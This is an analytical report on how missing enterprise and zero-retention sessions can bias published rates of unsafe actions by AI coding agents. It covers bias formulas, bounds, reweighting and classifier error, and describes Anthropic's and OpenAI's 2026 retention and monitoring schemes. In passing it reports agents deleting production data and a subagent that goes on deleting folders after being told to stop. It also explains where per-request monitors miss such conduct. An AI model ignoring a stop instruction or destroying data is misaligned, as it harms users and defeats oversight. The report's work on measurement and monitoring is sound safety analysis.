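A model trained on code from hobby projects and small firms may have had little training on systems like a bank's. This gap doesn't measure how often an agent misbehaves on such systems, and the model may still do well on them, because developers can write artificial examples for it to train on. Without real sessions, though, it is harder for developers to know how realistic those examples are.

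The consent filter also limits research that appears to cover businesses. Johnston and colleagues classify the tasks of organisational users, but they measured task length only for individuals who allow training on their data. A model read these users' prompts and estimated how long an experienced person would need for each task without AI. The share of these users who had sent at least one task estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Long tasks matter for safety because the agent takes more steps before anyone looks at the result. Because OpenAI's figures on this rise cover only individuals, applying them to Enterprise accounts would be a guess.

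OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reused old ChatGPT conversations, had the same filter. Such tests are valuable because they start from situations that users really created, but they are limited to what those users did with the product. Only 4.2% of the messages in the ChatGPT study concerned programming, and nearly three-quarters of consumer messages weren't for work. Conversations like these would give a developer many requests for advice and very few chances to see an agent handle a live database. In a separate test, OpenAI planted a user's data and checked whether the model overwrote it. That test doesn't depend on which users consented, because OpenAI built the situation itself.

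AI developers also check their classifiers on data from their own staff, which introduces a different bias. Johnston and colleagues compared their classifier's labels for user type with the job titles of a small sample of OpenAI employees. The classifier labeled over 90% of the engineers as developers and over 90% of the sales staff as general knowledge workers. But OpenAI's staff use Codex in unusual ways. At the 99th percentile, they ran about 71 hours of agent work in a day by running several agents at once. A classifier that labels their sessions correctly could still mislabel a beginner's.

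### Consumer accounts and hobbyists

The claim under test treats consumers and hobbyists as much the same. For coding agents, this seems to be wrong.

Johnston and colleagues gave each Codex user the label that appeared most often in their recent requests. About 8% of individual accounts and about 4% of organisational accounts fell into the personal categories, such as hobbies, household tasks, personal finance and entertainment. Full-stack engineers, who work on both the visible and hidden parts of an application, were the largest type in both groups, at 21% of individual accounts and 18% of organisational ones.

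The 8% probably understates hobby use. The classifier has a separate label for software development, so someone who builds a game at home for fun could count as a developer. In the June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic found that the Claude Code topics that grew most at weekends included gaming, quantitative trading and AI agent design, while backend architecture and API debugging were among those that shrank most. Hobbyists, or professionals on their days off, are clearly in the data, but we can't tell from these shifts how many there are.

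Chat use is much more personal than coding-agent use. The index classified about 35% of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork (an Anthropic product for work beyond coding) as personal on weekdays, and just under 50% at weekends. Claude Code and the API had lower rates. Applying the ChatGPT study's 73% to coding agents would greatly exaggerate the share of hobby use. The measures aren't strictly comparable, since the ChatGPT study counts messages and the index counts conversations, but the difference between products is large enough that this shouldn't change the conclusion.

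In its expertise study, Anthropic inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions. It instructed the classifier not to treat coding itself as evidence that someone codes for a living, so a lawyer who writes a script to check contracts counts as a lawyer. Software and data jobs still formed the largest group, followed by business and finance. Among other occupations, management, sales and law were growing fastest. The remaining sessions, roughly 30%, contained no usable sign of the user's occupation, and hobbyists may be more common among them.

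Consumer accounts also contain consequential work. The Stanford group in Anthropic's pilot studied only consumer-plan conversations. Anthropic reports that in more than half of them, people delegated something consequential, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Most of these people were seeking guidance, not using agents with access to anyone's systems, and a model classified which conversations were consequential.

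An analyst who has only consumer data should therefore describe it as data from people whose use isn't covered by an employer's contract. Many of them are freelancers, employees who use personal accounts at work, or owners of small firms. They do much of the same work as the bank's engineer, but no security department has chosen their settings.

### How much business activity remains visible

OpenAI's Codex study is direct evidence that developers can observe organisational users as well as consumers. Its researchers used automated classifiers on organisational accounts and published what those users did, without reading their messages. Businesses are also more likely to be heavy users of the agent. Among active organisational users, 17.3% had used Codex in the previous 28 days, and Codex produced 63.3% of the output tokens in their accounts. OpenAI could use the same method to count unsafe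 actions by organisational users.

Anthropic can also observe the many API customers that have no zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, and it has studied their traffic in its autonomy research and in several editions of the Economic Index. A software company that builds a customer-service agent on the standard API contributes to these data, although it may never have separately consented to a study.

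This coverage may be incomplete for some customers, because a customer with ZDR can appear in counts of users and tokens while its prompts are unavailable for later classification. Johnston and colleagues don't mention ZDR in their main text, so it isn't clear whether they treat such customers differently in their organisational sample. Their results by job title come from an even smaller group, the firms for which OpenAI had good information about titles. At the median firm in this group, OpenAI knew the titles of 84.2% of workers. Firms that give a supplier so much information about their staff may also be more willing to share other data.

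To settle this, a developer would have to publish the share of its agent activity that falls under zero data retention (ZDR). It should count tool calls or sessions rather than customers, because a bank might be one customer among 10,000 but account for 3% of tool calls and an even larger share of the calls that touch payment systems. The developer could calculate this from billing records and metadata without reading or storing any prompts. It would also have to separately report how much activity goes through clouds where another company handles the data, though it may not know that figure accurately.

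The evidence so far shows that training data, tests made from real conversations, outside research and donated transcripts lean toward consumers, and that public transcripts lean toward people who work in the open. Developers' own usage studies lean that way much less, and some include a great deal of business activity. The groups most consistently missing are customers who reach the models through other companies' clouds, unattended coding agents and probably zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers. Many of these are businesses, including small firms that run scripts overnight as well as banks.

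### How the missing deployments may differ

People who look after live systems make up a larger share of organisational users than of individual users. In the Codex study, 11% of organisational users worked in DevOps or site reliability, which involve releasing software and keeping it running, compared with 5% of individual users. Backend engineers, who work on servers and databases, made up 10% of organisational users and 5% of individual users. An agent that helps with this work is more likely to need production credentials, the passwords and keys to systems that customers depend on. A mistaken deletion in one of those systems can interrupt a service for thousands of people, whereas the same command on a hobbyist's laptop usually harms one person.

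However, some users in the published data also run agents on live systems. The share of Anthropic's interactive Claude Code sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. PocketOS, whose agent deleted its production database, was a small company. Consumer data may contain enough such cases to reveal a fault, even if the fault occurs at a different rate at banks.

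Businesses that use the API also leave more of the work to the model. In the September 2025 Economic Index, Anthropic classified 77% of business API use as automation, in which people hand over a task with little back-and-forth, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. Automation still dominated API traffic in the January 2026 edition. As with overnight build pipelines, nobody may be there to interrupt a bad command. The automation percentages in both editions also don't measure whether firms check the output before using it.

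The user's skill could raise or lower the rate. Anthropic rated how well each person in its expertise study seemed to understand the task. Sessions rated novice reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If a bank's engineers know their systems well, they may notice a dangerous plan sooner than the average consumer would.

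But skilled users also let the agent do more at a time. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions on average, compared with about five for a novice's. More actions between prompts give the agent more chances to make a mistake before the user reacts. Job title is a poor proxy for this kind of knowledge. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs, a much smaller gap than the one between novices and the rest.

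In some respects, ordinary businesses and individuals use agents similarly. About 67% of organisational Codex users and 64% of individual users never ran two agents at once during the week that Johnston and colleagues examined. Roughly 30% of organisational users and 26% of individual users invoked a skill, a saved set of instructions for a recurring task. On these measures, individuals would be a reasonable substitute for employees of ordinary businesses. OpenAI's staff would be a poor one, since 96% used skills and only 11% never ran agents in parallel.

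The Codex study reports running time, parallel agents and skills, but not the safeguards that could matter most: which users had a sandbox, who approved commands, and whether a colleague reviewed the code before release. A bank that enforces stricter settings may well have fewer accidents per session. But the availability of a setting to administrators isn't evidence that banks use it, and a firm that trusts its sandbox may let agents run for longer.

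Regulated data mainly change the consequences of an agent's mistakes. A hobbyist can ignore it if an agent copies a file of test names to the wrong folder, but the same action may be a reportable breach if the file contains patients' records or details of a planned merger. A dataset that counts both as "file copied to wrong location" could show identical rates for hobbyists and for hospitals or banks, without recording how much the consequences differ.

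Any such comparison also goes out of date quickly. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI's staff used Codex in the second half of 2025 much as outside organisations did in June 2026, with engineers well ahead of other departments. Codex's share of output tokens in OpenAI functions such as law and recruiting then rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month. Other companies may move more slowly, because OpenAI had unlimited use and an internal training campaign. If they follow, organisations will soon differ more from individuals than they did in the June data, and an analyst who uses consumers to represent organisations will have to repeat the comparison.

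## Calculate how far the missing users could change a safety rate

Organisational and individual users of coding agents work on different systems and give the agent different amounts of freedom. Missing sessions can therefore distort a published rate of unsafe actions, by an amount that depends on what share of sessions is missing and how much they differ from the rest. An analyst can calculate the possible error before anyone agrees to release more data.

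### The bias formula

Take all of an agent's sessions over some period, such as a month. Coverage, c, is the share of those sessions that the dataset could have recorded. The observed rate, r_o, is the share of covered sessions in which the agent did something unsafe. The unobserved rate, r_m, is the same share for the missing sessions. The true rate for all sessions, r, is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

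r = c·r_o + (1 − c)·r_m

If the developer publishes r_o as though it described everyone, the bias is

r_o − r = r_o − c·r_o − (1 − c)·r_m = (1 − c)(r_o − r_m)

The bias is the missing share multiplied by the difference between the two rates. A positive bias means the published rate is too high. The bias is zero if no sessions are missing or if the missing sessions are as risky as the others.

Survey researchers have used this result for decades, because people who don't answer a survey are missing from its data, just as unrecorded sessions are missing from a developer's. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the share of people who didn't respond and the size of the bias.

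Medical researchers sometimes know the outcomes of patients who refused to take part in a study, so they can check the formula. In *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026) had permission to read the charts of 2,202 men having a first prostate biopsy. A separate study had asked the same men for written consent. High-grade cancer was found in 422 of the 1,238 who consented (34.1%) and 429 of the 964 who didn't (44.5%). Since 56% of the men consented, the bias is 0.44 × (34.1% − 44.5%), or about −4.6 percentage points. A study limited to men who consented would have reported a rate of 34%, when the rate among all the men was nearly 39%.

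Public reports can't supply the observed rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of public failures, records a malware campaign as one entry, however many victims it had, and warns that its counts can't be used to estimate how often failures occur.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer's data cover 60% of an agent's sessions and show an unsafe action in 2 of every 10,000. Both numbers are invented.

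| If the missing sessions have | Calculation, per 10,000 sessions | True rate | Published rate of 2 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times the observed rate | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 | 5.2 | 3.2 too low |
| The same rate | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 | 2.0 | Correct |
| Half the observed rate | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 too high |

The developer's dataset would be identical in all three rows, so finding out which row is true requires evidence from outside the dataset.

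The missing sessions can't have a rate below zero, so the true rate is at least 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per 10,000. The developer could therefore be overstating the true rate by at most two-thirds, but could be understating it many times over.

It is hard to tell from the kind of users who are missing whether a measured rate is too high or too low. A bank's caution would lower its rate, for example, but its use of unattended agents could raise it. Medical research gives little support for guessing. In the prostate study, the patients who consented were healthier than the rest. In *REPRESENT*, a study of more than 40,000 Swiss hospital patients, those who consented to research had more illnesses overall, and were more likely to have cancer or chronic heart disease but less likely to have dementia or a drug problem. Data from the consenting patients alone would therefore overstate how common some conditions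 were and understate others. An agent dataset could likewise overstate accidental deletions and understate leaked passwords.

### A larger dataset doesn't help

If the developer examines 400,000 covered sessions and finds 80 with unsafe actions, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.4 per 10,000. With 4 million sessions and 800 unsafe ones, it narrows to about 1.9 to 2.1. If the missing sessions have five times the observed rate, the true rate is 5.2 per 10,000 in both examples. The larger study looks more reliable because its interval is narrower, but its estimate is just as far from the true rate.

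*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 American presidential election, shows that when people's chance of being in the sample is related to their answer, the true value falls further outside the confidence interval as the sample grows. Statisticians call this the big data paradox.

One way to measure the effect of this bias is to find the size of a random sample with the same typical error. A random sample of n sessions has a typical error of √(r(1 − r)/n), which equals the bias of 3.2 per 10,000 when n is about 5,000. Millions of sessions from the covered 60% would therefore estimate the overall rate about as well as 5,000 sessions drawn at random from all users, which would be expected to contain two or three unsafe actions.

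The missing users distort the rate because being in the dataset is correlated with having the outcome. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) calls this the data defect correlation, and in the example it is only about −0.017. Because unsafe actions are rare, even a fivefold difference in risk produces a correlation that most analysts would dismiss.

### Worst-case bounds and a limit on the ratio

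An analyst who refuses to guess r_m can still calculate the range in which the true rate must lie. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains this method, which economists call partial identification: it combines the data with only those assumptions that are well supported, and reports a range where they don't yield a single number. With no assumptions at all, r_m could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting those two values into the formula gives

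c·r_o ≤ r ≤ c·r_o + (1 − c)

The width of this range is 1 − c, the missing share. In the example, the true rate lies between 1.2 and about 4,001 per 10,000. The rate would reach the upper end only if every unrecorded session contained an unsafe action, which is implausible.

These bounds can be informative when the outcome is common, as in an election. They are nearly useless for rare events, because the upper bound then depends almost entirely on the missing share. To show this way that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer would need to cover about 99.92% of sessions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) adds that only better data, such as data with a smaller share missing, will narrow such bounds, not more data of the same kind.

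A limit on how different the missing sessions can be is much more useful. If k is the ratio r_m / r_o, the formula becomes

r = r_o × [c + (1 − c)·k]

| Assumed range for k | Resulting range for r, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| No limit | 1.2 to 4,001 |
| One-tenth to 10 | 1.3 to 9.2 |
| One-half to 5 | 1.6 to 5.2 |
| One-half to 2 | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Exactly 1 | 2.0 |

A developer makes the assumption in the last row, usually without saying so, when it applies the observed rate to everyone. Statisticians call a version of this assumption "missing at random", and Manski considers it rarely credible for data that researchers collect by passive observation. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. Rows further down the table give more precise answers but require assumptions that are harder to defend.

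Benchmarks give some idea of what limit is reasonable. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tests how agents act when a task carries risk. Frontier models acted unsafely in 26.8–40.0% of cases that offered no safe way to do what the user asked, compared with 5.4–7.4% of cases that did. The situation alone changed the rate roughly four- to sevenfold. Real users face a mixture of situations, so the rates for two groups of customers would normally differ by less than that.

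But some safeguards could produce a much larger difference. A sandbox that stops an agent from writing outside the project folder should bring deletions of home directories close to zero. If nearly all the covered users had such a sandbox and the missing users didn't, k could easily exceed 10. The analyst therefore has to choose the limit separately for each kind of unsafe action.

Instead of defending one limit, the analyst can calculate the value of k at which the conclusion would change. If T is the highest rate that the developer considers acceptable, that value is

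k* = (T / r_o − c) / (1 − c)

With a threshold of 5 per 10,000, k* is (2.5 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 4.75. The agent meets the threshold unless the missing sessions are more than 4.75 times as risky as the observed ones. That limit would be 16 times if coverage were 90%, and about 3.1 times if it were 30%.

Knowing why sessions are missing also narrows the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applied this idea to a survey of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection unrelated to HIV status. Suppose 15 percentage points of the missing 40% of sessions were lost at random from otherwise covered accounts when a logging server failed. It is reasonable to give those sessions the observed rate of 2 per 10,000. If the other 25 points have five times that rate, the true rate is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.0 per 10,000, down from 5.2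 when all the missing sessions have the higher rate.

A comparison between two versions of an agent can be accurate even when the rates themselves are wrong. If c and k are the same for both versions, the bracket in the formula cancels, and a halving of the observed rate means a halving of the true one. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) similarly concludes that a huge online survey gave unreliable overall vaccination rates, but that patterns within it could still be informative. For agents, though, k may not stay the same. If the sites that opt out of metrics also miss automatic updates, k would rise as the published rate fell.

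### Reweighting by account type

If a developer knows each account type's share of all sessions, perhaps from billing records, it can give more weight to the sessions it observes from underrepresented types. Pollsters do this when they reach too few young people. The figures below are again invented, with the same overall coverage of 60% and observed rate of 2 per 10,000.

| Account type | Share of all sessions | Share of recorded sessions | Observed rate per 10,000 | Weight |
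|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 50% | 75% | 1 | 50 / 75 ≈ 0.67 |
| Business on standard terms | 35% | 25% | 5 | 35 / 25 = 1.4 |
| Zero retention or another company's cloud | 15% | 0% | No data | 15 / 0, undefined |

Consumers are overrepresented among the recorded sessions and have the lower rate, so the raw figure of 2 is too low even for the two account types the developer can observe. Weighting each type's rate by its true share gives (50 × 1 + 35 × 5) / 85, or about 2.6 per 10,000.

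The calculation can't cover the 15% of sessions in the last row, because the data include none of them. Some analysts drop such a group and rescale the other shares to 100%, as the calculation above did by dividing by 85. Presenting the resulting 2.6 as the rate for all users assumes that the missing customers resemble the average of the other groups. If they instead have the same rate as other businesses, the overall rate is 3.0. It is 6.0 if their rate is five times that of other businesses, and 2.25 if they never have an accident.

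If every group has some recorded sessions, reweighting can work well. The National Research Council describes an education survey in which women responded more often than men, and weighting by sex resolved the problem. Weighting works if the men who answered were like the men who didn't. For agents, the recorded business sessions have to resemble the unrecorded ones.

The recorded sessions won't resemble the missing ones if customers opt out because the work is risky. In the table, businesses on standard terms account for 35% of all sessions, but the developer has records of fewer than half of these. Suppose the firms withheld the rest because the agents were working on payment systems, and the rate in those sessions is 20 per 10,000. The true rate for consumers and these businesses together would then be about 6.2 per 10,000. Reweighting would still give 2.6, because it makes up for the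 missing sessions by counting the safer, recorded ones more heavily. The developer would have data from every account type in the calculation and would see no sign of the error.

Surveys of volunteering show this failure. People who do volunteer work are also more willing to answer surveys, and the National Research Council notes that this holds within demographic groups, so the usual weights can't correct it. In the prostate study, adjusting for age, race, biopsy year and three clinical measures widened the difference between the groups. The odds of cancer among men who consented were 0.61 times those of the others before the adjustment and 0.41 times after it. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse* (2024) calls the assumption behind the usual survey weights implausible for people who decline voluntary surveys, but notes that survey designers mostly use it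 anyway.

How a developer asks for permission affects how many users are missing from the data. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna et al., 2023) reviewed 15 studies of the reuse of health records. In the one study that tried both methods, 21% of people agreed when asked to opt in, and 95.6% stayed in when they were included by default. Users must opt in to upload a Claude Code transcript after a survey, so the uploads are likely to be less representative than the metrics collected by default. But opt-out data can still be misleading if the few users who leave do the most dangerous work.

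Better variables may make the method partly usable. If the developer knew which sessions had passwords to live systems, and had recorded at least some of those sessions without further selecting them by risk, it could weight by that access as well as by account type. It would still have to check the result against evidence from outside the dataset. The US National Center for Education Statistics' *Statistical Standards* require an evaluation of possible bias before release whenever a survey's response rate is below 85%. One method they list is a short follow-up survey of the people who didn't respond. Under that rule, a dataset with 60% coverage would need a bias evaluation before publication.

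### When the developer finds no unsafe actions

A developer that finds no accidental deletion of a home directory in 300,000 sessions can't conclude that the rate is zero, but it can calculate an upper bound. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent sessions contain no such event is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n, or 1 in 100,000 for 300,000 sessions.

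This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for surgeons who have not seen a particular serious complication, as long as n is above 30.

The bound applies only to the population the sessions came from. If all 300,000 sessions came from consumers, the rule gives no bound for banks. *Missing data as data* illustrates the point with burglary. A report of no burglaries from 99% of a city's residents is better evidence that burglary is rare there than the same report from 10%.

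The ratio method can mislead when no events are observed, because five times a rate of zero is still zero, which implies that the missing sessions carry no risk. The formula should use the upper bound on the observed rate. If that bound is 1 in 100,000, coverage is 60%, and missing sessions are up to five times as risky as observed ones, the bound for all sessions is (0.6 + 0.4 × 5) × 1 in 100,000, or 2.6 in 100,000.

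*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups within a dataset. If only 3,000 of the 300,000 sessions gave the agent full access without a sandbox, the bound for that kind of session is 1 in 1,000. This weaker figure is the one that applies to a reader who runs the agent that way.

The rule also assumes that the sessions are independent. Suppose the 300,000 sessions came from 300 customers, and the fault depends on how each customer has set up its machines. The developer has then tested only 300 setups, and can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 100 customers have a setup that triggers the fault.

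### Imperfect detection

So far the arithmetic has assumed that the developer's classifier makes no mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe sessions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe sessions that it correctly leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

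Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the observed group's true rate is 2 per 10,000, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. It will flag about 11.6 sessions per 10,000, and the correction will recover the true rate. But if the developer believes the specificity is 99.89%, the corrected rate falls to about 0.75 per 10,000, and at 99.88% it is negative. An error of one or two hundredths of a percentage point can therefore ruin the estimate, and ruling out an error that small would take an enormous number of test sessions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the correction indiscriminately, and rare events seem to be one of the worst cases for it.

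If people can read the flagged sessions and discard the false alarms, the developer only has to correct for the cases the classifier misses, by dividing the confirmed rate by the classifier's sensitivity. With 80% sensitivity, 1.6 confirmed cases per 10,000 sessions means a true rate of 2 per 10,000. The upper bound from the rule of three is also divided by sensitivity, which gives 3 / (n × sensitivity). If a classifier catches half of all deletions and finds none in 300,000 sessions, the upper bound on the deletion rate is 1 in 50,000.

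A check that never flags anything may have a sensitivity near zero, in which case it supports no bound. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated check passed all 100 rounds in one batch of test conversations, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 rounds, the language model that scored the conversations wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check that decided whether a round had failed didn't use those notes and tested only for crashes and a few fixed errors. Zhang and colleagues work at a small company and tested one agent on conversations they had generated to be difficult, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but it is still risky to treat an absence of flags as good news.

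A classifier's sensitivity can also differ between groups. One tuned on hobby projects may miss a disaster in a bank's unfamiliar internal tools. The bank's sessions would then look safer than they are, even if the developer had all of them.

### Severity

Counting every unsafe action equally can give the wrong answer about danger even when the rate is right. Expected harm is the rate multiplied by the average harm per event. If s_o and s_m are the average harms in the observed and missing sessions, the expected harm per session is

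h = c·r_o·s_o + (1 − c)·r_m·s_m

In the reassuring row of the first example, the missing sessions have half the observed rate of unsafe actions, but each of those actions could do more harm. If an unsafe action loses one hour of work on average in the observed sessions, and 50 hours in the missing ones because those agents have access to production systems, the expected harm per 10,000 sessions is 0.6 × 2 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 × 50 = 21.2 hours. A developer that looked only at its own data would expect 2 hours, so it would overstate the rate of unsafe actions and understate the harm more than tenfold.

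*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm. The chance of harm depends on how much the system does without a person. The paper suggests measuring the chance of failure from sources such as records of near misses, which are failures that somebody caught before the system acted on them. If a bank's engineers reject a dangerous command from its system every week, the system has a high failure rate but has caused little harm so far. Harm would increase quickly if the bank removed the approval step.

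Average harm is harder to estimate than a rate because a few huge losses can dominate it. If 1 in 1,000 production accidents caused a loss of 100,000 hours, those accidents alone would add 100 hours to the average, yet a collection of 50 production accidents would have about a 95% chance of including none of them. Publishing separate rates for minor and serious events is safer than publishing a single severity score.

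### A form of words for an honest claim

A published rate should come with its population, coverage, period and detection method, and with the ratio at which the conclusion would change. Using the invented figures, a developer could write:

> In June, the agent deleted files that its user wanted to keep in an estimated 2 of every 10,000 interactive sessions on consumer and standard business accounts. We could examine only these sessions, which were about 60% of the agent's total that month. A classifier flagged possible cases, and reviewers confirmed 1.6 per 10,000. The classifier caught 80% of the deletions we planted in tests, so we raised the estimate to 2 to allow for cases it missed. The other 40% of sessions include those of customers with zero data retention and customers of other clouds. If the rate in those sessions is more than 4.75 times our estimate for the sessions we examined,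 the overall rate is above our limit of 5 per 10,000. Accidents in the unexamined sessions may also be more serious.

The developer should choose the limit of 5 before it sees the results, so that it can't pick one that makes the ratio look reassuring. If it doesn't know how many sessions ran through other companies' clouds, it should also give a range for coverage. If coverage could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, the ratio at which the conclusion changes is between 4 and 6. A developer that can't estimate coverage at all can still publish the rate for the accounts it examined, as long as it doesn't present that as the agent's overall rate.

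## Monitor enterprise agents by requiring retention or by using customer-held storage

A developer whose data cover 60% of an agent's sessions can narrow the range of possible true rates by recovering records of the other 40%. Many of the missing sessions probably belong to businesses with zero data retention (ZDR), and both Anthropic and OpenAI changed how they monitor those businesses in 2026. Anthropic first required customers of its most capable models to let it keep their content for 30 days. Each company then announced a system that lets the customer hold the records while the developer's software checks them.

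The companies made these changes to detect serious misuse and misbehaviour by agents, not to count accidents. They argue that some cases become visible only when a system compares many requests, so a system that checks each request and then discards it would miss them.

### Why checking one request at a time can fail

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the examples of people repeatedly probing a model's safeguards, coordinating several accounts, and disguising a threat as routine research. Anthropic adds the example of stolen credentials. A thief using a bank's API key might send requests that each look normal, and only a comparison with the bank's usual traffic would show that somebody else was using the key.

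Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 10,000, and the developer reviews an account when the probability of an attack reaches 10%. The account sends a request of a kind that attackers send three times as often as other customers do. This triples the odds, making them 3 to 10,000, and each further request of that kind triples them again if it is independent evidence.

| Requests examined together | Odds of an attack | Probability of an attack | Result |
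|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 10,000 | 0.03% | No review |
| 4 | 81 to 10,000 | 0.8% | No review |
| 6 | 729 to 10,000 | 6.8% | No review |
| 7 | 2,187 to 10,000 | 18% | Review |
| 8 | 6,561 to 10,000 | 40% | Review |

A system that deletes each request after scoring it would give all eight a probability of 0.03%, and the account would never come up for review.

The same can happen with an agent that nobody is misusing. OpenAI mentions an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. Suppose the bank's engineer tells the main agent to stop, but a subagent keeps deleting folders. The subagent's requests don't include her message, so a check of those requests would find an ordinary cleanup. A similar gap would hide the loss of the `ledger-2019` folder.

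A single request often includes the earlier conversation, though, because the client resends it each time. When one agent works alone in one conversation, a check of its latest request can cover most of what it has done. The check can miss work done by subagents, in earlier sessions or under other accounts, and anything removed when the history was shortened. The engineer's original accident involved none of these, so a classifier could have caught it immediately without storing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI would need to look for that kind of mistake, regardless of how long they keep the text.

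The cases that do require comparison also require storing some data. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. He sees the companies as disagreeing about who should hold the evidence.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In an April 2026 note on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, Anthropic reported that it had finished an internal study of how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. On 9 June it began keeping the prompts and outputs of Covered Models for 30 days.

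The rule affected only organisations that had ZDR, including those that buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Nothing changed for consumers or for businesses on standard terms, because Anthropic already stored their content. The affected organisations are some of the customers whose absence could bias the evidence toward consumers, so in principle the rule directly corrects that bias.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both added on 9 November 2026. Anthropic keeps data from these models for at least 30 days, then deletes it automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer. The rule doesn't cover older Claude models, so a bank that insists on zero data retention (ZDR) can keep using one of those.

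That choice creates a new selection problem. If cautious firms stay on older models, the retained sessions from Fable 5.2 will come disproportionately from firms that are less concerned about retention. Any difference in accident rates between old and new models could then reflect differences between their customers.

The retained content also doesn't always go to Anthropic, which says that Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform keep it in their own environments. A customer with ZDR on Microsoft Foundry has to create a separate Azure subscription to use a Covered Model. The rule therefore creates records of many sessions that would otherwise have left none, but Anthropic can't necessarily study the records that Amazon or Google holds.

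Anthropic limits who may open a conversation and records every instance of human access in a log that reviewers can't alter or suppress. Eligible customers can also encrypt some of their stored data with a key they control. According to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys*, the customer's cloud provider logs every operation that Anthropic performs with the key. A bank could use that log to see when Anthropic's systems decrypted its data, but not what a program did with the text afterwards.

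The key also lets the customer block access to the evidence. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour of the customer disabling the key, and can't recover the data if the customer deletes the key. A firm that panicked after an accident could make the whole record unreadable to Anthropic the same day.

None of this satisfied many regulated customers. Their contracts and confidentiality duties were obstacles, and they also wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees, already trained and cleared to see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. According to CX Today, Anthropic backed away from the 30-day requirement in September, less than three months after introducing it. The rule remains the default for Covered Models, but eligible customers can now avoid it.

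### OpenAI's power to withdraw ZDR

OpenAI presented its own system as a way to keep offering ZDR. But in its documentation, it reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for particular customers, with prior written notice. It can replace those arrangements with either of two forms of retention.

Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing (formerly "Eyes Off"), OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Staff can't review the content unless the law requires it. The exception for images of suspected child sexual abuse still applies.

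Safety Retention applies when OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent what it calls "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that content. The customer's other content stays under the existing arrangement.

OpenAI couldn't use Safety Retention to estimate how often agents cause accidents, because it selects customers by risk and then their sessions by suspected violation. Private Retention might be more useful. In its terms for the Decisions API, OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated safety review, and that the same policy applies to its Responses API, which many agents use. If the sample is random, it would include sessions that no classifier had flagged, and OpenAI could use it to estimate how many problems its classifiers miss. OpenAI's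 documentation doesn't describe how it draws the sample, and the stated purpose is safety review, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could use the sample to study accidents.

### Customer-held storage, step by step

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. If the bank used it with ZDR, an agent session would go through roughly these steps.

1. The agent sends its requests to OpenAI, and the existing automated checks examine each interaction separately.
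2. The content goes to storage that the bank controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that uses its own storage, with encryption keys that the bank controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.
3. OpenAI's automated systems read the content of related interactions together and look for patterns.
4. If the systems find a risk, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, without any prompts or responses.
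5. OpenAI decides from that signal whether to enforce its policies. The bank can investigate in its own records, and it may choose to show OpenAI some of the content.

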